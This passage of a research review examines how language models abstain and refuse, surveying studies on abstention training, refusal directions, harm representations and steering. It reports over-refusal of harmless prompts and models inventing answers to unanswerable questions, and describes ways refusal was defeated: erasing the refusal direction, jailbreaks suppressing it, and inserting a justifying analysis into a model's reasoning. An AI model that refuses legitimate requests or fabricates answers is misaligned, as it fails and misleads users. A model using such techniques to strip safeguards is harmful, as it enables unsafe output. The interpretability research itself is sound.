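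Trust-Align's developers trained it to abstain whenever the supplied documents do not contain the answer, whereas DECLINECRAFT also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. Under the narrower rule, Trust-Align would be right to decline an answerable question if the search had missed the relevant passage. But the search found the intended passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missed passages can explain only about 9 of the 56 percentage points. Some questions also require combining several statements, and a model that answers only when the documents state the answer explicitly might decline those. Thakur and colleagues point out that they measured how the training carries over to a new setting, not how well the models do the task they were trained for. But a model that had learned to check whether documents contain an answer should still be able to do so when the documents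 are about Minecraft.

Models without this training have the opposite problem when they must rely on memory. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, they attempted 91% of the answerable questions without documents, but their answers earned only 24% of the available marks. They admitted ignorance on only 17% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 56% when they had five passages to read. Models may find it easier to act on a gap in a passage, such as a list of every kind of horse armour except copper, than on a gap in their own memory.

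Larger and newer models were no better at admitting ignorance, although larger ones answered more questions correctly. When models had no documents, turning on extended reasoning reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13. About half of the lost abstentions became claims that the thing asked about doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues note that the result changes under a more lenient rule that counts such claims as abstentions.

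### Uneven results across kinds of question

If a model had one general concept of "this cannot be answered", training that improved one kind of abstention should usually improve the others. Kirichenko and colleagues compared 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets covering their six situations. Models declined anywhere from almost all the unanswerable questions in one set of famous unknowns to almost none in a set of medical questions with missing details.

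Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive versions of the openly documented Tülu 3 series. Supervised fine-tuning and training on preference pairs improved abstention in most situations. But on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, the model declined less often after training than before, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the training data contained few questions of this kind. This looks like the model learned a cluster of prompts rather than the concept, but nobody has tested the explanation by adding such questions and repeating the training.

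Abstention got worse again in the last stage of Tülu's training, which rewarded answers that a program could check. The drop was larger in models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematics problems.

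A reward for correct answers would teach this if every training problem had a correct answer, because abstaining would never earn a reward, as in Kang and colleagues' second reward scheme. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, so they may still have been able to detect that something was wrong. Instructions describing when to abstain also improved the results without causing many more mistaken abstentions.

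### When an extra option prompts abstention

Whether a model abstains can also depend on the answer choices it is offered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every puzzle had one of those two answers, but when the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

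When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often. They argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. But one model explained that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, and a person who was unsure and had no better option might do the same. The result therefore shows that the effect hardly depends on the word used, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty is false.

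When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the abandoned puzzles again, the models got about 66% right. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing alone would give 50%, so a model that guessed whenever it didn't know would need to know only about a third of the answers to score 66%. Most of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable.

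The models' remaining answers support this. On FLD, the harder of the two puzzle sets, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 78% of the time when it had to choose true or false. With the extra option, it abstained on 42% of the puzzles and was right on 92% of those it answered. Accuracy on the answered puzzles rose by 6 to 14 points in all six combinations of model and puzzle set. The models also abstained more often on puzzles that required more steps, and they chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer. With the extra option, the models seem to have abstained more readily but not arbitrarily.

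The same manipulation had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. One reason may be that in logic puzzles "unknown" can also be a correct answer, meaning that the given facts don't settle the question. When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed this to the puzzle rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases.

Ling and colleagues trace this confusion to training. Training examples end in the same "unknown" whether nobody could solve the problem or it was just too hard for the model, so they don't teach the model to tell the two cases apart. In the Gemma 4 family, fine-tuning to follow instructions increased this kind of abstention in the small models, but the difference largely disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

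### One example with a missing premise

The best evidence that abstention training can teach the intended concept comes from an experiment with a single training question. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) starts from the observation that reasoning models often notice that a problem lacks a necessary fact, then invent the fact and answer. The training question gives the price of a payphone call after the first 16 minutes and asks what a 36-minute call would cost, but omits the initial price.

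They used two copies of the same model. The teacher copy never changed, and its instructions told it to answer if the given information was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. The student copy had no instructions. At each training step, the student wrote 32 responses to the payphone question. Li and Gu then compared the two copies' predictions for every token the student had written, and adjusted the student to reduce

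L = average over responses of (1/T) · Σ KL(student ‖ teacher)

The sum runs over the T tokens of a response. Dividing by T stops long, circular responses from dominating the training. The student received neither the answer nor a label marking the question as unanswerable. After ten steps, Li and Gu tested the student on 404 unanswerable questions and 340 answerable ones.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, including several comparison runs that used a different training question but were otherwise identical.

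| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Original, with the teacher's instructions | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Payphone question with the price restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
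| A different solvable arithmetic problem | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.3% |
| Vague questions without mathematics (average of five) | 76.7% | 85.5% | 5.4% |

The restored payphone question has the same topic and nearly all the same words as the original, but training on it produced no gain, so the improvement did not come from payphones, prices or arithmetic. The vague questions support the same conclusion. One mentions a hidden factor that changed an unnamed outcome and asks for the specific cause. It has almost nothing in common with the mathematics problems in the test except that information is missing, yet training on such questions made the model much better at declining those problems.

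Training on the payphone question also carried over to history and to graduate-level science, where the model's rate of declining unanswerable questions nearly tripled to 72.5%. A model that had learned only a cluster of similar prompts would probably not generalize this far.

Two of Li and Gu's other results strengthen their case, though they interpret them differently. They trained on two supposedly unanswerable questions on which the student and teacher had disagreed least, and found almost no improvement. Both questions have answers, so the teacher had no reason to abstain and the student had nothing to learn. One asks for the largest angle of a triangle whose two larger angles are two and three times the smallest, which is 90 degrees. The other, about sharing out gold coins, has the answer 155. Li and Gu instead describe the questions as intricate puzzles on which even the teacher hesitates.

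The different solvable arithmetic problem is harder to explain, because it has no missing premise but still raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 47% to 61%. The student may therefore pick up some of the teacher's tendency to abstain even when the training question gives no reason to abstain. A third solvable problem, in algebra, raised abstention only to 50%.

The payphone training changed little except Qwen3-4B's threshold for abstaining. The model's d′, the measure used for refusals, was about 2.9 both before and after training, counting half a mistaken abstention for the original model, which made none. Unlike in the Trust-Align models, this shift did little harm, because Qwen3-4B already separated the two kinds of question well but abstained too rarely. Before training, its written reasoning identified the missing information in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but it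 still answered 43% of those 316. After training, it identified the missing information in 356 and answered 4.5% of those.

The student got the concept from the teacher's instructions, which stated when to abstain. The experiment shows that a model that already understands that instruction can learn from one example to follow it unprompted, but not that refusals or "I don't know" labels would teach the concept to a model that lacked it. The amount of training also mattered. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached its best overall accuracy of 80.4% after four steps and fell to 73.1% by the tenth.

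The training also transferred across subjects more than across kinds of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues had made the science questions unanswerable by deleting their context, so these too lacked information that a careful reader would notice was missing. None of this required the model to know the limits of its own knowledge. Li and Gu report that with longer training the model increasingly declined hard science questions that did have answers, apparently because not knowing a fact resembles not having been given one. They expect developers to need a stronger teacher or a way to check facts against outside sources for mistakes that the teacher copy doesn't notice either.

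## What refusal responds to inside the model

A model that answers a disguised harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these cases, but the model's activations might. Researchers can look in the activations for separate signals of harm and of upcoming refusal, then change one to see how that affects the other. Most researchers start from a single direction in activation space.

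### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones through each of 13 open chat models. The harmful instructions came from four collections of malicious requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca. For each prompt, they recorded the activation x at a given layer, at one of the fixed markers that a chat template inserts between the user's message and the response. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

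r = (1/128) · Σ x(harmful prompt) − (1/128) · Σ x(harmless prompt)

r points from the centre of the harmless prompts to the centre of the harmful ones. Each combination of layer and marker gives a different r. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a further 64 prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least.

The arrow alone shows only that the two sets of prompts differ. To test whether it affects refusal, Arditi and colleagues intervened on the activations. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of every activation along r, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. When they added r to the activations for everyday instructions, the models refused those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially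 harmful".

Erasing the direction had much less effect on Llama 2 when it had its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models. Llama 2 can probably refuse without using this direction, so a single direction does not fully account for its refusals.

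### What goes into the averages

Malicious requests and everyday instructions differ in more than harm. Suppose an activation is a sum of contributions from harm, wording, topic and the model's plan to refuse, each with its own direction u. The difference between the averages is then

r = Δharm · u₁ + Δwording · u₂ + Δtopic · u₃ + Δplan · u₄ + …

where each Δ measures how much the two sets of prompts differ on average in that respect. In the data that Arditi and colleagues used, all four differences are probably large. Their interventions show that something in r affects refusal, but not which term is responsible. The yoga reply has at least two explanations. Adding r may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then give the reason that refusals usually give.

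Researchers also choose the two sets of prompts in different ways. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts the model refused with those it didn't, whether or not they were harmful. If a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt and answers nearly every harmless one, this gives almost the same arrow as comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

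### Harm and refusal at different positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied such mistakes at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat template adds after the instruction. They had noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often without these markers, which suggested that the decision to refuse sometimes forms at the markers.

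At each position, the researchers averaged the model's activations separately for harmful prompts it refused and harmless prompts it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for prompts the model handled wrongly.

| The model's mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful prompt | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
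| Refused a harmless prompt | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

The model's internal representations of prompts grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model was about to refuse a few tokens later. Harmless prompts that models refuse usually sound alarming, but at the earlier position they grouped with other harmless prompts, which suggests that the earlier signal is not just a response to vocabulary. The model seems to have had the information that these prompts were harmless and refused them anyway.

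Jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but for some of them the harm signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harm signal. In the model Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8%. The harm signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

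To test whether the harm and refusal signals have different effects, the researchers computed a harm direction from activations at the end of the instruction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt makes a model refuse, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer for harmless prompts from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

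The result for the refusal direction is hard to interpret because "No" is also a refusal word. A push towards refusal words would produce "No" even if the model now judged the prompt to be harmful. The researchers told a reader who asked about this under their post on the forum LessWrong that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words rather than a true decision to decline. The result for the harm direction doesn't have this problem, because the answer changed to a word of agreement.

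Later attempts to repeat that result had mixed success. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same size.

The LessWrong post adds that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Different judgements of harm may therefore lead to one common refusal signal. That would help explain why removing refusals on one subject weakened refusals on others in the experiment by Mushtaq and colleagues.

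If models represent harm and refusal separately, developers might make them safer by tying the two together. *HARC* (2026) describes fine-tuning that couples the harm and refusal directions at positions in both the prompt and the response, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. It also reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the response begins, whereas Zhao and colleagues found some jailbreaks that left the harm signal largely intact. Coupling should help most against jailbreaks that leave the harm signal intact, because it relies on that signal to trigger refusal.

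### Harmful clusters that do not guarantee refusal

A model could also have learned to refuse any prompt whose activations fall in certain clusters. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) offers a way to check this. The method processes activations one at a time, adding each to an existing example's region if it is close enough to that example and starting a new region if not. It does not use labels, so any division between harmful and harmless prompts comes from the activations.

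Rumbelow applied this to 1,176 harmful prompts and 1,176 harmless ones from Alpaca, using activations at the end of the prompt. Before instruction tuning, at most 23% of the harmful prompts fell in regions containing no harmless ones in Gemma-2-2B, and at most 53% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had also trained to refuse, the figures were 99% and 100% at the layers with the clearest separation. Grouping the prompts by the words they contained put only 27% of the harmful ones in wholly harmful groups, so shared vocabulary explains little of the separation.

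The tuned models still answered some harmful prompts: 78 for Llama, 75 of them in wholly harmful regions, and 34 for Gemma, 32 of them in such regions. Llama failed to refuse at least one prompt in 39 of its 91 wholly harmful regions, and Gemma in 14 of its 37. Being in a harmful region therefore does not determine whether a prompt is refused. Rumbelow concludes that these failures happen after the model has represented the harm.

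This conclusion depends on what the regions represent. They could reflect subject or style rather than harm, because the harmful prompts came from collections of malicious requests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions. The word-based comparison rules out only the simplest version of this explanation. The data also contained no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds, so the results don't show whether such prompts fall in a harmful region.

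The findings on harmful prompts that the model answered also seem to contradict the table above. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the prompt, these were closer to harmless prompts, whereas Rumbelow found them in harmful regions. Their methods could explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues measured which of two averages a prompt was closer to, while Rumbelow divided the prompts into about 160 small regions. A prompt about fraud could share a region with other fraud prompts and still have moved towards the prompts that the model answers.

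Interventions suggest that refusal depends more on the clusters at layer 14 than on those at the layers where they are clearest. At layer 14, Rumbelow replaced the part of each activation associated with the harmful regions with its average value for harmless prompts. Gemma then gave the requested harmful content for 28 of 32 prompts (88%) and Llama for 29 (91%). At the layers she tested with the clearest separation, the same replacement produced harmful content for only 22% of prompts in Gemma and 16% in Llama. A probe or cluster plot can show a clean division between harmful and harmless prompts at a layer where changing that division has little effect on refusal.

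### Swapping parts of matched requests

Models learn about right and wrong before anyone trains them to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions inside released versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from many points in its training. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Late in pretraining, the direction that separates moral from neutral text had a similarity of 0.999 with its form at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated it once, to a similarity of 0.757, and later training barely changed it. The finished model's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.155 with the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests before fine-tuning. Refusal training seems to have built most of this signal from scratch.

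The next step was to find out whether refusal uses what the model knows about morality. Reblitz-Richardson ran a swap test, which works as follows:

1. Take a matched pair of requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with managing them honestly.
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Run one request again with activations from the other swapped in, and measure how far the model's state just before the response moves along the refusal direction.
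4. Repeat the swap, but exchange only the part of the activations that lies in the moral subspace, a set of directions that separate moral from neutral text.
5. Divide the movement in step 4 by the movement in step 3.

With k directions in the moral subspace, the result is

R(k) = movement from swapping k moral directions / movement from swapping everything

R would be 1 if refusal depended only on moral content within those directions, and 0 if it did not depend on that content at all. Reblitz-Richardson made the same measurement for moral judgement, using the direction that separates the model's states before it approves and before it disapproves of something.

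| Moral directions swapped | R for refusal | R for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Adding more moral directions to the swap kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off near 0.24, so about 76% of what affected refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Swapping a single direction for harm, which lies partly outside the moral subspace, had an effect of 0.33 on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow representation of harm, while moral judgement uses much more of what the model has learned.

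The harm direction accounts for nearly all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal, but a value of 0.33 means that about two thirds of the full effect came from something else. Proxy features could supply some of the remainder, because matched requests differ in wording as well as harm. The model might also represent harm in several directions, of which this one captures only a part. Swapping activations between requests that differ in wording but are equally harmful would help to tell these explanations apart.

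The numbers are also uncertain. The refusal results come from 42 pairs, and the 95% interval for the last one runs from 0.13 to 0.41. In a direct comparison, the share for judgement exceeded the share for refusal by 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the true difference could be zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving this difference would require about 140 pairs. The test also measures movement inside the model, not whether its response changed.

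In another intervention on OLMo-3, erasing the refusal direction at a single layer unexpectedly raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had refused. Removing the direction more thoroughly, on a different set of requests, cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero. The apparent role of a direction can therefore depend on how researchers remove it.

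### When a narrow harm signal is enough

Developers may want refusal to depend on something narrower than moral judgement, because they train models to refuse harmful requests, not every request that involves wrongdoing. A novelist may want help with a scene in which a character lies, and a model can classify the lie as wrong and still write the scene. A narrow harm signal would work well for this purpose if it tracked harm accurately.

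It would work less well where harm depends on details such as permission or motive, as in the filing-cabinet example. If permission affects how a model classifies an action but not whether it refuses, the model can classify the theft as wrong and still help with it. OLMo-3's behaviour is consistent with this concern. Reblitz-Richardson wrote similarly worded requests that escalated from planning a household budget to laundering money, and the model refused no more than 17% of them at any level. The samples were small, so that figure is rough, but the model responded only weakly to worsening intent.

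Refusal depends on different information in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral subspace gave 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone gave 0.59 for refusal. Refusal in this model therefore depends on broader moral content than harm alone. Erasing its refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to about 60%, whereas erasing random directions left it at about 75%. In Qwen2.5-7B, which fell between the two models, swapping the moral subspace gave 0.54 for refusal and swapping the harm direction alone gave 0.38, but 19 pairs were too few to show how its refusal compares with its moral judgement.

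Llama-3.1-8B refused prompts because of their form, despite its broader moral content. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Llama refused nearly all the harmless encoded prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B answered most of them. A model's access to moral knowledge seems to be separate from its resistance to proxies such as form.

Refusal can also depend on an argument, as it did in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons in writing before it responds. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an analysis explaining why a request was dangerous, the model refused all 7 of the harmless requests he tried. When he inserted an analysis explaining why a request was legitimate, it answered 6 of 10 harmful requests that it had always refused. Its refusals evidently depend partly on its stated reasons, which helps when those reasons are sound but makes the model vulnerable to manipulation when someone else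 supplies them.

### Where wrongly refused prompts lie

Two studies reach opposite conclusions about where wrongly refused prompts lie in a model's activations. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) find that these prompts overlap with malicious ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) find them among harmless prompts for the same task.

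Zhang and colleagues trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 harmless Alpaca prompts, and the probes did this well at most layers. But they classified 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble malicious ones much as they did the malicious prompts. This agrees with the overlap that Chen and colleagues found in gradients.

But the probes were not trained to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones on the same subjects. A probe that learned only to separate alarming subjects from everyday ones would do equally well on the training task and make the same errors on OR-Bench. The model may contain a more precise harm signal that the training task did not require the probe to use.

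Maskey and colleagues put alarming text inside harmless tasks, for example by asking Llama-3.1-8B to classify the sentiment of a question about killing someone. At layer 12, the model's activations grouped mainly by task. Translation requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them, and within each group, the activations for refused prompts differed only slightly from the rest.

Maskey and colleagues also computed two refusal directions, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused. At layer 17, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41. They conclude that over-refusal depends on the task, while refusal of harmful prompts follows much the same direction across tasks.

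A small example shows how both studies can be right about where prompts lie. Suppose we describe each prompt by two numbers, one for its task or subject and one for the model's tendency to refuse it:

| Prompt | Task or subject | Tendency to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of a plain sentence, answered | 0 | 0 |
| Translation of an alarming sentence, refused | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful request, refused | 4 | 2 |

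The refused translation is 2 units from the answered translation and 4 from the harmful request, so it lies with its task, as in the study by Maskey and colleagues. If we measure both refusal directions from the answered translation, the direction for over-refusal is (0, 2) and the direction for harmful refusal is (4, 2). Their cosine similarity is

(0 × 4 + 2 × 2) / (2 × √20) ≈ 0.45

Yet the tendency to refuse is the same in both cases. The similarity is low only because the harmful request also belongs to a different task, so a value of 0.41 could come from a single refusal signal mixed with task differences.

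An OR-Bench prompt, however, shares its subject with harmful requests. In the example, its first number would be close to 4, near the harmful request and far from an everyday instruction. Zhang and colleagues would then find overlap even if the refusal itself had not changed.

Differences in layer and position further complicate the comparison. Mohammad reports in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that a prompt's surface form appears in early layers, while its intent becomes clear later. Chen and colleagues' plots showed almost the opposite for over-refusal, with harmful prompts and look-alikes mixing more in deeper layers. One possible reason is that deep layers also represent the coming refusal, which both kinds of prompt may share.

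The token position where activations are read could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues and Maskey and colleagues both used the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. Position therefore cannot explain why the first two studies disagree, but it limits what either can show about harm. If activations were read at the end of the instruction instead, wrongly refused prompts might group with harmless ones in both datasets.

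Maskey and colleagues found that their probe could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful prompts almost perfectly from the first layer, before the model has done much processing. They warn that the probe may have detected which dataset the text came from. The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' probes, since their malicious, harmless and over-refused prompts came from three separate datasets.

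The evidence for a separate over-refusal direction also weakened with more data. The first analysis used 48 wrongly refused prompts from only two tasks. When Maskey and colleagues extended it to 233 prompts from twelve tasks, the similarity between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama, a single direction captured 80% of the variation across tasks in harmful-refusal directions, but only 47% of the variation in over-refusal directions. That gap was only 4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma. Over-refusal seems to depend strongly on the task in Llama, but there is much less evidence for this in the other models.

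Researchers could make a better comparison by putting Kwon's four combinations of content and wording into the same tasks and measuring the activations at both positions that Zhao and colleagues used.

Training provides some indirect evidence that overlap between the activations of malicious and over-refused prompts matters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models to resist jailbreaks but gave less weight to malicious prompts whose activations resembled those of over-refused ones. They also trained the models to refuse after the start of a harmful answer, so the gains cannot be attributed to the weighting alone. In Llama-3-8B, average attack success fell from 13.7% to 8.6% and over-refusal fell from 40.3% to 25.4%. In Mistral-7B, attack success fell from 46.1% to 12.2%, but over-refusal rose from 13.5% to 21.0%. If we count failed attacks as refusals, d′, which measures how well refusal separates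 harmful from harmless prompts, rose from roughly 1.3 to 2.0 in Llama and from 1.2 to 2.0 in Mistral. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed.

### What steering changes

Adding a moderate amount of a direction that represents harm should make a model refuse borderline harmful prompts before clearly harmless ones, while adding a direction that represents only the decision to refuse should increase refusals of everything. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of steering with 11 refusal directions. They computed each direction either from 32 prompts of one kind that a model should decline, such as hate speech, requests for help with crime or incomplete questions, or from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

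The directions for different kinds of legitimate refusal differed considerably. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the 0.41 that Maskey and colleagues found is unremarkable.

Their effects on the refusal rate, however, were almost the same. Joad and colleagues used a test set of 100 prompts that a model should decline and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. Under strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the first group and 93% to 100% of the second, whichever direction the researchers used. It refused far more often but was no better at distinguishing the two groups. Weaker steering was somewhat more selective, but it still increased refusals of both.

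The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. Steering with a direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it was an AI, while safety directions led it to mention harm or illegality. To check that the prompts' topic did not cause this difference, Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts to keep their subject but ask for something the model could not do. Steering with a direction from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six types of rewriting had no such effect, perhaps because the model still detected the harmful subject.

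These results suggest that one shared control sets how readily a model refuses, while other features affect how it explains the refusal. Joad and colleagues found further support for this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal and others in only one or two.

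Erasing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Erasing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma reversed at most 14.1% of refusals on a mixed test set, while erasing the best direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt reversed 81.1%. In a mixture, features specific to one kind of prompt partly cancel out, which leaves more of what the refusals have in common. An average over one narrow set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to refusal in general, even if adding it makes a model refuse everything.

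A general refusal direction affects both justified and mistaken refusals, so erasing it is an imprecise way to correct over-refusal. When Maskey and colleagues erased it from Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 55% to 25%, but refusals of harmful prompts fell from 65% to 20%, so the model ended up refusing harmful prompts less often than harmless ones.

Steering adapted to each task did better. It eliminated mistaken refusals in the test and left the model refusing 30% of harmful prompts, which raised the difference between the two rates to 30 points. But the model still lost more than half of its justified refusals. Maskey and colleagues recommend such steering only for tasks that a developer has already identified as harmless with high confidence.

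## Whether ignorance and harm lead to the same refusal mechanism

Joad and colleagues found that steering a model along any of eleven refusal directions made it decline more requests of every kind. Some of those directions came from harmless prompts, such as incomplete questions. "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" may therefore share part of a mechanism, although ignorance and harm are unrelated properties. If both act through one signal, abstention training partly teaches the model to decline in general, and training meant to improve one behaviour would also change the other.

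### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of ignorance in Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the activations at the end of each name, and scored each feature by

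score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

Reversing the subtraction gives a score for known names. Some features scored highly for all four kinds of name, most clearly in the middle layers. For example, the best feature for unknown names was active on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented song, and the best feature for known names was active on "Yellow Submarine".

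These features affect whether the model declines to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It declined far fewer when they changed its parameters so that it could no longer write to that feature's direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, yet their features controlled whether the chat model declined. Chat training seems to have connected "I don't know" to a distinction that the base model already made.

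That distinction is still a proxy for whether the model can answer the question, since a model can recognise a player's name without knowing where he was born. Ferrando and colleagues left out names on which the model got only one fact right, so their results provide little evidence about cases where the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer.

Anthropic researchers traced a related pathway in 2025. According to the summary in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), the model declines by default, and features for known names suppress that default so that it answers. When the suppression misfires, the model makes up an answer. A familiar name attached to an unfamiliar fact could plausibly cause this.

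### Answering despite signs that there is no answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it writes anything. They listed the tokens that typically begin an admission of ignorance and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

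A negative margin means that the model leans towards abstaining. The sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that nobody can answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which was missing. They measured how well the margin separated these from answerable questions using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The average was 0.81, but the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

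To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer, the two main kinds of component in these networks. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They classified a component as promoting abstaining if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open, and as promoting answering if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close. Typically, about 5% of a model's components fell into one of these groups.

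The components that promote answering tended to come earlier, and in the first 60% to 70% of the network they outnumbered those that promote abstaining by more than two to one. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were amplified a thousandfold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a bias toward answering builds up inside the model, and that the correction often comes too late and is too weak to reverse it.

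The models' error rates complicate this account. They answered 29.6% of the unanswerable test questions but also abstained on 32.0% of the answerable ones. Their d′ was about 1.0 and their c was close to zero, so they had no general bias towards answering. Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions to 19.7% but raised the rate of abstentions on answerable ones to 41.5%. Because d′ hardly changed, a stronger correction mostly shifts the threshold for abstaining.

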